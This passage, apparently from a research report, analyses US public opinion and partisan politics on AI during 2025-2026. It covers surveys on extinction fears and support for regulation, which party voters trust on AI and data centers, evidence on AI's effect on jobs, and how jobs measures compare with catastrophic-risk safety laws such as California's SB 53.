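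Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because respondents chose among ranges and the median moved up by one range.

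Newcomers raised their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The share of the whole group who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

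The audience was far from typical. It had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, there was no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree. The result suggests that fear of extinction can grow when people new to the argument hear it at length. It cannot show whether that fear displaced any other, since the survey had no questions about jobs or other fears.

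### Perceived risk and support for rules

Competition between fears of AI may matter less if any such fear makes people want AI regulated. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 overall and 5.40 among Americans. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw the reverse, with country, age, education, income, ideology and several other factors held constant. Left-right ideology and occupation made no significant difference. A survey cannot show that perceived risk caused the support, but the link holds across people with very different politics and jobs.

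Lundgren and Tallberg then asked respondents to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals, with three pairs each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal had three randomly assigned features: whether it aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the features were random, they could estimate how much each one raised a proposal's chance of being chosen.

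| Feature | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instead of innovation | +12.1 points | +11.8 points | +13.7 points |
| Governments instead of technology firms | +0.6 points | +4.6 points | +3.4 points |
| International instead of national rules | +2.2 points | +1.6 points | +5.0 points |

The preference for safety was almost as strong for offices and factories as for battlefields, but the preference for government rules was weaker in the workplace. The 0.6-point difference there was too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because people see firms as the natural managers of work. People who think about AI mainly in terms of work might therefore want safety as much as anyone but care less about who enforces it. That matters for licensing and mandatory testing, which depend on public authority.

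The survey showed respondents the three subjects in random order. To check the survey's method, Lundgren and Tallberg examined whether answers differed for subjects that came later. If thinking about one danger used up concern for the next, the preference for safety should have weakened, but it did not change significantly. The preference for government rules was 4.0 points stronger in the second subject and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first, which is closer to spillover than to crowding out. These effects occurred over a few minutes, though, and respondents may have been getting used to the questions.

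The study cannot show which fear shaped respondents' answers. One question was whether AI was a risk to "human society", and "people's safety against AI harms" could mean protection from a bioweapon to one respondent and from losing a job to another. People who are more afraid of AI, for whatever reason, also seem more supportive of rules, though not necessarily the rules in the safety agenda.

### Scarce attention outside people's heads

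There is stronger evidence that attention is limited than that worry is. Evensen and colleagues found that concern about climate change held up during the pandemic. But among nearly 124 million UK tweets, they found that mentions of "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the months after. In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found that attention to climate change and terrorism fell as COVID-19 spread, but worry about them did not. Their later article, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023), concluded that there may be a limited pool of attention but that evidence for a limited pool of worry is weak.

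Attention may still affect worry eventually. CU Boulder (2020), the university's account of a psychology experiment, reports that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Leaf Van Boven, the study's senior author, said a risk seems less dangerous when people are not actively attending to it. If the same holds for AI, news coverage dominated by layoffs could slowly weaken fear of catastrophe even if no one heard an argument against it. The British surveys found no such decline over 14 months, but they measured a concern the public had held for much longer.

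Weber also described how acting on one danger, rather than worrying about it, could push out another. She called this single action bias: people who take one step against a risk tend to stop there, whether or not it was the best step. Farmers worried about global warming changed their production methods, changed their pricing, or lobbied the government, but hardly ever did more than one. Nobody has shown that legislatures behave this way about AI. If they do, a law on layoff reporting could reduce the pressure for further action on AI, even from voters who still wanted testing and licensing, and leave both undone.

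Institutions face tighter limits than individuals because the time and money they spend on one problem can't go to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's evidence against the idea that one fear about AI distracts individuals from another, but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented present harms less visible. Safety advocates fear the reverse, that present concerns will displace catastrophic risk. Both could happen, since agendas have limited room and whichever concern controls them can push out the other.

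Some institutions have less room on their agendas than others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of the most advanced models, and adding one subject did not require removing another. But a congressional committee with one hearing date left before a recess has to choose between a witness on layoffs and a witness on loss of control, or split the time between them. An editor with space for one AI story on the front page faces the same choice, even if every reader is worried about both.

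## Which party voters trust on AI

Parties have limited time and money, and they prefer to spend them on issues where voters already trust them. If voters came to trust one party more than the other on AI, that party would have a reason to keep AI in the news and could choose which of its dangers to emphasize. A party trusted on wages and prices would probably choose jobs or electricity bills.

### How a party comes to own an issue

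Issue ownership is political scientists' term for a party's lasting reputation for caring about an issue or handling it better than its rivals. John Petrocik set out the theory in a 1996 article on American presidential elections. A party earns the reputation by working for many years on a problem that matters to its supporters, as Democrats did with social welfare and Republicans with crime. Petrocik thought campaigns rarely change voters' minds about which party handles an issue better, so each party tries to get voters to think about its own issues when they choose. In Chong and Druckman's formula, each party tries to change the weights rather than the scores.

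Petrocik also described a temporary advantage, which he compared to a lease. If prices soar or a war goes badly under one party, the other party can gain voters' trust on that issue without having done anything to earn it. It can lose that trust just as quickly once it holds office and gets the blame.

In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Patrick Egan found that parties give priority to the issues they own, with more spending and legislation. He also found that their policies on those issues are not especially popular, and that conditions do not improve more when they govern. Parties pay less attention to public opinion on the issues they own, he found, which leaves them freer to please their activists.

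Voters may link a party to an issue without trusting the party to handle it well. Someone who has seen dozens of Democratic advertisements about data centers may think of Democrats when the subject comes up and still doubt that they would do anything useful. Most pollsters ask only which party people trust or which would do a better job, so their polls can miss a link that advertising has made.

When voters come to trust one party more on an issue, that party can win votes by raising it. But the cause tends to lose the other party's support, because that party has little to gain from debating the issue and can please its own voters by opposing the remedies. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so an AI testing bill that one party strongly supports could fail where a bill with mild support from both would pass.

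Climate change is an issue on which voters clearly trust one party more. The Environmental Voter Project's *Midterm Battleground State Poll* (2026), a survey of 5,014 likely voters in eight states with Senate races, found that 46% thought Democrats did a better job on climate and pollution and 21% thought Republicans did. It was the Democrats' widest lead on any issue. Yet Democratic voters ranked climate only fifth among 11 priorities, and many Democratic politicians now avoid the subject, which the project calls "climate hushing" and wants them to stop. A party that voters trust on an issue may therefore still not campaign on it, especially if the issue has as little salience as AI had in Cygnal's figures.

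### The polls from December 2025 to October 2026

Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, found that almost equal shares of registered voters trusted each party on AI in December 2025, while more than half trusted neither or were unsure. The three researchers work for Navigator Research, a polling project whose advisers come mostly from progressive groups and unions. An NBC News poll from February 27 to March 3, 2026 found that 20% of registered voters thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would, while 33% thought both parties were inadequate and 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026).

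Seven weeks after NBC's poll, 51% of voters in a Fox News poll chose Democrats and 46% chose Republicans. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) described the five-point gap as within the margin of error. Only 3% of voters chose neither party, so Fox's question must have pushed people to choose, and public opinion had not swung by 30 points since NBC's poll.

In July, the Pew Research Center asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, and 51% said neither. But in the same survey, Republicans led by 14 points on crime, and Democrats led by 14 on both health care and the environment (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

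Pollsters asked which party voters trust on AI more often in the autumn, after AI leaders had called for slower development and President Trump had rejected the idea. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that put Republicans ahead by two points. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 13. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported a nine-point Democratic lead in a survey of October 1 to 5, while the AP-NORC survey in between had the parties two points apart.

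The last column of the table counts only people who picked a party, which removes much of the effect of whether a poll offered a "neither" option.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Picked neither party | Democratic share of those who picked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, December 4–8, 2025 (Russell and colleagues) | 23% | 25% | 52% | 48% |
| NBC, February 27–March 3 (The Washington Times) | 19% | 20% | 61% | 49% |
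| Fox News, April 17–20 (Balara) | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 (Rothschild) | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 (Labow) | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac, published September 29 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| Navigator, October 1–5 (Navigator Research) | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

On this measure, the Democratic share stayed between 48% and 53% in five of the seven polls and was higher in the other two, both taken in the weeks just before the election. Democrats may have been gaining a lead. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on 1,074 likely voters in mid-September, also gave the party a "significant advantage." But AP-NORC interviewed people in the same week that Quinnipiac published its result and found almost no gap. Only Navigator polled twice, and its two surveys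 are not directly comparable because the October report set Democrats against "Trump and Republicans." Adding an unpopular president's name could account for some of the shift.

The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was close to their general lead that month, when Quinnipiac found voters preferring a Democratic House by 51% to 39%. It may therefore not show any particular trust in the party on AI. Democrats led by the same 13 points on the cost of living and by 24 on health care. In the New York Times/Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which they did not lead.

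*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported from the AP-NORC data that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on AI, and that roughly three in ten on each side trusted neither party. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but fewer than a quarter preferred the Democrats on the issue.

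### Data centers as the exception

Democrats have their widest lead on data centers. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reported that a post-election Hart Research poll for the advocacy group Climate Power found battleground voters favoring Democrats on the issue by 21 points. The group said neither party had an edge in August. When the post-election poll asked whose interests Trump and Republicans favored, 56% of voters picked data centers and 20% picked the public.

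A 21-point lead is much larger than the general Democratic advantage in such places. In a June survey by Hart of 51 competitive House districts, voters preferred Democrats for Congress by 49% to 43%. But the purpose of that survey was to learn which messages could help Democrats win, according to Garin and Campbell's *Building Energy Affordability into Campaigns’ Messaging* (2026). Climate Power was a sponsor of both polls. Its founders were the Sierra Club, a second environmental organization, and the advocacy arm of a liberal think tank. Over the summer it was advising candidates on data centers, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026). Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported that in August it also sent the party's national and campaign committees a memo on the subject. So Climate Power urged Democrats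 to campaign on data centers and also sponsored the poll in which the campaign was credited with success.

Polls for other sponsors or from earlier in the year show a smaller Democratic lead or none. For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, Climate Power asked 5,428 people in January and February which of two randomly paired politicians or institutions would better protect communities from data centers. People chose their governor in 66% of the pairings, congressional Democrats in 48% and congressional Republicans in 43%. An undated poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group that blames misinformation for opposition to data centers, found the parties tied at 38%.

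The change after August is still plausible, because Democrats campaigned on the issue, as Petrocik's theory predicts a party with an advantage will do. Climate Power, citing the tracking firm AdImpact, put spending on advertisements that mentioned AI data centers at $311 million, in 137 races across 42 states. Democrats paid for $234 million of it, about three-quarters, and Republicans for $71 million. Voters in battleground districts would have seen much of this advertising. Hart also surveyed them after Democrats had won an election, which may have improved their opinion of the party.

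CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. It also found that most Republicans did not want a data center in their area but mainly voted Republican anyway. If Democrats do have an advantage on this issue, it is among people who disagree with them on many others.

### Leicht's forecast

In 2025, before any of these polls, Anton Leicht predicted in *AI & Jobs* that Democrats would tend toward a jobs-based message against AI and large technology companies, while Republicans would defend their record. The prediction rests on four pressures.

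The message suits Democrats because their economic populists already campaign against powerful companies and for workers' security. Republicans can sometimes compete for the same voters by siding with blue-collar workers against urban elites, but this is harder to do on AI because the Trump administration has appeared so publicly with technology executives.

Incumbency works against Republicans too. A party that governs while AI spreads, and promotes it, cannot easily campaign against it, just as a party in office during high inflation struggles to campaign on prices. Turning against AI would also split the Republican coalition and put donations from the technology industry at risk.

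Leicht argues that AI threatens office work more than manual work and junior staff more than senior staff, so the people most exposed are young and urban and tend to vote Democratic. Democratic politicians would face anxious constituents, while Republicans could treat the losses as someone else's problem. Leicht was unsure how much weight to give this argument, because anxiety about losing a job usually affects votes more than actual job losses do, and that anxiety may not closely match who is most exposed.

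Republicans could tell an optimistic story in which the country loses some white-collar jobs but gains blue-collar ones building AI infrastructure. This would fit their case for tariffs, in which they also present manual work as especially valuable.

Leicht warned that people who want strict AI rules may be disappointed if they expect job losses to create support for regulation in both parties, because Republicans would have a strong interest in preventing voters from connecting the two.

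### How the forecast has held up

Workers exposed to AI live disproportionately in Democratic areas. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026) mapped counties by the share of their workers in jobs that AI could handle. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, among them Manhattan and Seattle's county (Fortune, 2026). That is a strong tilt, given that Trump won the great majority of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. But the other 38 voted for him, and Arizona and Georgia, swing states he carried, also have high exposure.

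A Tufts University study makes the geography of AI exposure look even worse for Republicans. Its lead researcher, Bhaskar Chakravorti, told Fortune (2026) that exposed workers are concentrated in a "Wired Belt" that includes the suburbs of large cities, many of them in swing states. Republicans can ignore Manhattan if they never win there, but they can't ignore the suburbs of Phoenix or Atlanta. Chakravorti also expects exposed workers to be unusually effective at politics because they write well and know how to reach their representatives.

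Exposure may also help Democrats for reasons other than fear. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) studied AI adoption and the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections with a shift-share design, which combines nationwide changes with earlier differences between local economies. Adoption raised the Democratic vote share. They attribute this to better local economies, which moved moderates to the left, and to new jobs that attracted educated workers, who already leaned that way. Their data end before the recent growth in worry about jobs, so layoffs could change the pattern. But the results show that high exposure in Democratic counties doesn't by itself mean people there are voting out of anxiety.

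Ratings of AI companies fit Leicht's view that Republicans would become tied to the industry. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reported that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap was 12 points by 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of one point, and it ranked 15th overall while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Democrats therefore seem to have turned against companies they associate with Trump more than against AI companies in general.

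Republican voters were much less attached to technology executives than Republican leaders were. Navigator found in October that Republicans viewed Elon Musk favorably by a margin of 31 points but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, unfavorably by 12. Most people had no opinion of Sam Altman, and 83% did not know Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

The Democratic advertisements of October 2026 are the most direct test of Leicht's forecast, and they only partly match it. *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reported that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together planned to spend $4 million against four Republican incumbents: Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin, Juan Ciscomani in Arizona, Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania and Tom Barrett in Michigan. As Leicht had predicted, Democrats were attacking and Republicans were defending a record in office. But the advertisements attacked the incumbents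 for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, not over jobs.

Tomorrow Together chose this subject because its polling found voters more concerned about the blocking of state rules than about data centers. Workbench Strategy, which conducted the polls, also asked voters which party they trusted to hold AI executives accountable, and Democrats led by seven to ten points in the four districts. Leicht had expected Republicans to do badly once pollsters asked who would defend Americans against AI developers, and this question is similar. But Tomorrow Together paid for the polls and had an attack to justify, and a lead of that size is ordinary for a year in which Democrats led on most things.

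The proposed ban on state AI regulation would have blocked state laws on testing dangerous models, as well as laws on hiring software and chatbots for children. Attacking the ban therefore defends both safety rules and worker protections. Few Republican senators stood by the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Such bipartisan votes are hard to repeat once voters trust one party more than the other on an issue.

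Leicht's optimistic scenario for Republicans expected new construction to give them good news, but by November voters in Hart's poll rated data centers 41 points more unfavorably than favorably. Construction jobs were a weak answer to people who blamed data centers for their electricity bills. The jobs message can work in a test run by a sympathetic sponsor. The Rainey Center found that telling voters about blue-collar jobs raised net support for data centers by 35 points.

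### AI as a whole or its costs

Neither party had a clear advantage in voters' trust on AI as a whole at the end of 2026. Democrats probably did lead on data centers, but that lead was new, and the estimate of its size comes from a sponsor with a stake in the issue. On AI in general, their lead was small or no larger than their lead on other issues. None of the polls included a question about which party people trusted on AI and jobs, so the evidence that voters favored Democrats on the economic side of AI covers only electricity bills and local construction.

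The Democrats' lead on costs looks more like one of Petrocik's leases than like ownership. Democrats gained on economic issues as Trump became less popular. *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026) reported that registered voters preferred Democrats on the cost of living by 38% to 27% in the autumn, whereas adults had been evenly split in February. About six in ten thought "focused on helping rich and powerful people" described the Republican Party very well, and about three in ten thought so of the Democrats. Data centers suited the accusation that Republicans help the rich and powerful. After January, Democrats will control Congress and share responsibility for prices. By Egan's account, they will keep the issue only if they give it priority in laws and budgets.

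Neither party owns the issue of catastrophic AI risk yet. Supporters of both parties want AI kept under human control, but the trust questions did not cover which party would do that better. Democrats could come to own the issue through Republicans' choices as well as their own. Trump told technology companies in September that they should regulate themselves, and attacked people who warn of disaster. Between September and October, Republicans in Navigator's surveys went from an even split on AI to viewing it favorably by 15 points. Some of them may have been following Trump. If Republicans also adopt his view of the warnings, then testing and licensing AI could become Democratic causes before Democrats have campaigned on either.

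## What would follow if jobs became the leading concern

Voters do not clearly trust either party more on AI overall, but both parties know how to campaign on jobs. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, written in early 2025, Anton Leicht argues that employment would displace other worries about AI once politicians took it up. OpenAI had just released Operator and Deep Research, which could do some office tasks on their own, and Leicht expected the politics of AI to change when such systems began to put people out of work.

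### How job loss could take over the debate

Leicht's argument starts from the fact that job loss is easy to see, because people notice when someone they know is out of work and the news media cover unemployment figures heavily. Earlier shocks often hit one region or industry, so everyone else could treat the losses as a local misfortune. Leicht expected AI to affect so many occupations that most people, in most places, would know someone who had lost a job to it.

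Leicht also thought job losses would change how people voted and that parties would have responses ready. They could negotiate job guarantees, slow adoption with oversight requirements, or ban AI from certain tasks. An easier option would be to withdraw the help AI companies rely on, such as quick permits and support for new power supplies. He thought some parties might do that before large losses occurred.

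If jobs became the leading concern, reporters would ask which occupation each new model threatened, and Congress would tie AI policy to labor and social policy. Because attention is limited, warnings about catastrophe and calls to outcompete China would get fewer headlines and lead to fewer bills, even if people feared a catastrophe as much as before.

A modest number of layoffs could move many votes. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites the economist George Stigler's observation that downturns swing far more votes than the newly unemployed could cast. Later research by Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg suggests this happens because people judge the economy by how their neighbors and people like themselves are doing.

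Leicht's historical examples suggest that the process can be slow. He traces a line from the Luddites, who attacked power looms in the early 19th century, to the British Labour Party, which took most of a century to appear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that there was little opposition to the automation already under way in software development. Leicht replied that no good data yet showed coding tools displacing programmers. His forecast therefore depends on AI displacing enough workers for people to notice.

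### What AI had done to employment by late 2026

Free Systems proposes that a real backlash, with demands for punitive policies, would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points and the public blamed AI. The threshold is arbitrary, as the essay acknowledges, but it makes the forecast testable.

Unemployment was nowhere near that threshold in November 2026. It was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add over 90,000. The low unemployment rate made the labor market look healthier than it was, because the labor force had shrunk by a million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). If those million people had counted as unemployed, the rate would have been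 about 4.6%, almost the same as a year before. One economist quoted by Carbonaro attributed the smaller supply of workers to aging and immigration, not AI.

Employers give AI a larger role in job cuts. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced cuts and the reasons companies give for them. Through November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The 2025 figure was about 5% of that year's total. But *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510. More than half of that drop came from government cutting fewer jobs. The cuts blamed on AI amount to about one worker in 1,200.

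Companies may also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that some layoffs seem intended to free up cash for AI investment or to reverse pandemic hiring sprees. It found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were causing mass layoffs, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed workers.

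The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap among young workers seemed to come from less hiring, not more firing. The economists do not claim to have proved that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

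Young workers in the industries most exposed to AI also fell behind in earlier downturns. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) found that by the end of 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 had fallen about 13% in those industries and risen about 9% in others, a relative decline of about 20%. The relative decline for workers aged 35 to 44 was about 5%, so the young had fallen about 16% further behind. The same calculation gives about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% for that of 2008–09, both long before ChatGPT. In those downturns exposed industries cut older workers too, which they do not seem to have done this time. Estimates from a household survey are smaller, ranging from about 2% to 12% depending on the method.

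SIEPR put the unemployment rate for recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in June, July and August of 2026, when many new graduates entered the job market, compared with earlier summers. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

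These findings are compatible if companies are hiring fewer juniors and the affected young people are finding other work. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that, since late 2022, employers in France have made fewer permanent hires of young people in exposed occupations and have also ended fewer contracts. Total employment at heavy users of AI did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

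Some signs point to wider effects. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarized a *Financial Times* article on a Goldman Sachs analysis, which found that unemployment rose with AI exposure in finance, telecommunications and administration. The newspaper attached many caveats. But EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that an October update by the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found no connection between AI use and employment. Brookings calls the early research inconclusive overall and a weak guide to the future.

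So far, the clearest effect AI may have had on work is on jobs that employers never filled. This fits Leicht's first premise poorly, because people notice when a neighbor is laid off and local news covers an office closing, but a vacancy that never appears is hard to notice. Graduates and their parents do notice, which may be why worry has grown fastest among young people while unemployment has stayed low.

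### Political demand without a workable policy

If job losses do become visible, politicians will need something to propose. In a companion essay, *Politics without Policy*, Leicht argued that support for action on AI and jobs was growing faster than the supply of good ideas. His test for a proposal was whether a mainstream politician would happily introduce it as a bill the next day, and he thought the leading ideas failed.

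A universal basic income would keep people solvent but would not restore their bargaining power, since a government could stop paying once it no longer needed their labor. It was also unpopular, and Leicht expected it to lose more support when opponents told voters they would be paying for it. Sam Altman proposed instead giving everyone a share of computing power, which few voters want. Rules that keep humans involved in important decisions look like red tape, and the industry is moving toward systems that work alone. Legal barriers to using AI would please some unions, but Leicht thought competition would gradually weaken the barriers.

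He expected repackaged older causes to fill the gap, such as limits on automation like those at American ports, the breakup of technology companies, or tariffs. Specialists in advanced AI, including safety groups, would lose their place as advisers because they had nothing usable to offer. This could hurt the safety agenda more than losing press coverage, because a group without an answer on layoffs may not get the meeting with Congress in which it could also have raised bioweapons.

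Part of this has already happened. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter (Senator Mark Warner, 2025). It would first cover publicly traded companies, and regulators would decide which private ones to include (Workplace Privacy Report, 2025). The Senate sent the bill to its labor committee (U.S. Senate, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025). In July 2026, a bipartisan pair of senators was still pressing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

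Other senators have proposed spending money. Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a bill under which the companies that benefit most from AI would pay into a federal trust fund for workers. A bill Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Mainstream politicians are therefore willing to introduce bills, but these would measure or soften job losses and do little to prevent them. In November, the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo still told the *Newsweek* audience that there was no "robust policy response," as Mills reported, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell when automation had caused a layoff.

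The AI companies have published larger plans. According to Free Systems, OpenAI's April 2026 paper suggested a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund seeded partly by AI companies, and a tax on robots. Anthropic's October 2025 paper raised the possibility of sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and help for displaced workers modeled on the aid for people who lose jobs to foreign trade.

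Free Systems doubts that such plans can settle the matter. It argues that Americans won the New Deal through strikes and the threat of more radical movements, and that the public will treat a bargain written by the companies causing the disruption as an opening offer. If layoffs come, it expects demands for bans on AI in whole sectors, worker consent to automation and much higher taxes. It advises the companies to focus on data about displacement, so that the people affected can negotiate with good information.

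### Jobs measures and safety measures compared

The table lists the main jobs proposals alongside measures from the safety agenda. Two of the safety measures already exist, SB 53 as a California law on catastrophic risk and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act as a bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in 2025. SB 7 was a California bill on automated management. Nobody has measured the effects in the last column, which are judgments based on how each measure would work.

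| Measure | Who must act | What triggers the rule | Effect on the chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs agenda** | | | |
| Reports on AI and jobs (Warner–Hawley bill) | Public companies and federal agencies | The end of each quarter | None directly |
| Trust fund for workers (Kelly bill) | Companies that benefit most from AI | Gains from AI | Little, unless payments were large enough to slow investment |
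| 52 weeks of unemployment benefits (Wyden bill) | Government | A jump in the jobless rate | None |
| 32-hour week at full pay (OpenAI) | Employers | None proposed | None |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Government and AI companies | None proposed | Unclear; it could give voters a stake in faster AI growth |
| Tax on computing power (Anthropic) | Whoever pays for the computing | Use of computing power | Possibly lower, if it made the largest models costlier to train |
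| Limits on automated management (SB 7) | Employers | Using software to make decisions about workers | Close to none |
| **Safety agenda** | | | |
| Published safety plans and incident reports (SB 53) | The largest AI developers | Training a very large model, or a serious incident | Somewhat lower, through outside scrutiny |
| Federal evaluation before release (Hawley–Blumenthal bill) | Developers and the government | Plans to release an advanced model | Lower, if the tests detect the danger |
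| Security rules for dangerous models | Developers | Having such a model | Lower for theft and misuse, little change for loss of control |

The biggest difference between the jobs measures and the safety measures is timing. Most of the jobs measures respond to harm after it has happened, which is reasonable when the harm is a lost salary that can be replaced. Wyden's bill, for example, would do nothing until unemployment rose. The safety measures mostly apply while a developer is building a model or preparing to release it, because responding after a catastrophe would be too late.

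Jobs measures and safety rules also cover different organizations. A rule on automated management covers any employer that buys the software, while the safety rules cover a small number of laboratories. Congress could pass every jobs measure in the table without changing what those laboratories have to do before a release. Substitution would occur if voters accepted those measures as the answer to AI in general.

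The sector bans that Free Systems expects after a wave of layoffs might do more, because they could slow the next round of models by cutting AI companies' revenue. But they would not specifically target dangerous models. Banning AI from insurance offices, for example, would not stop a laboratory from training a model that could help design a pathogen.

Some lawmakers have worked on both jobs and catastrophic AI risk. Hawley sponsored the layoff-reporting bill, and in September 2026 he and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

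### The two California bills of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide within about two weeks on two bills the legislature had passed, one on catastrophic AI risk and one on AI and labor.

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, by Senator Jerry McNerney. Employers would have had to tell workers when they used automated systems to make decisions about them, and could not have relied on software alone, without human review, to discipline or fire anyone. Business groups fought the bill. Newsom vetoed it in October, writing that its notice rules were unfocused and would cover even the most harmless tools.

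SB 53, by Senator Scott Wiener, addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law also protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on September 29.

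The jobs bill failed and the catastrophe bill became law, even though jobs were a far more familiar worry than catastrophe in 2025 and unions are among the most powerful groups in Sacramento. This is evidence against a simple version of Leicht's argument. The legislature took up both bills, so one did not crowd out the other.

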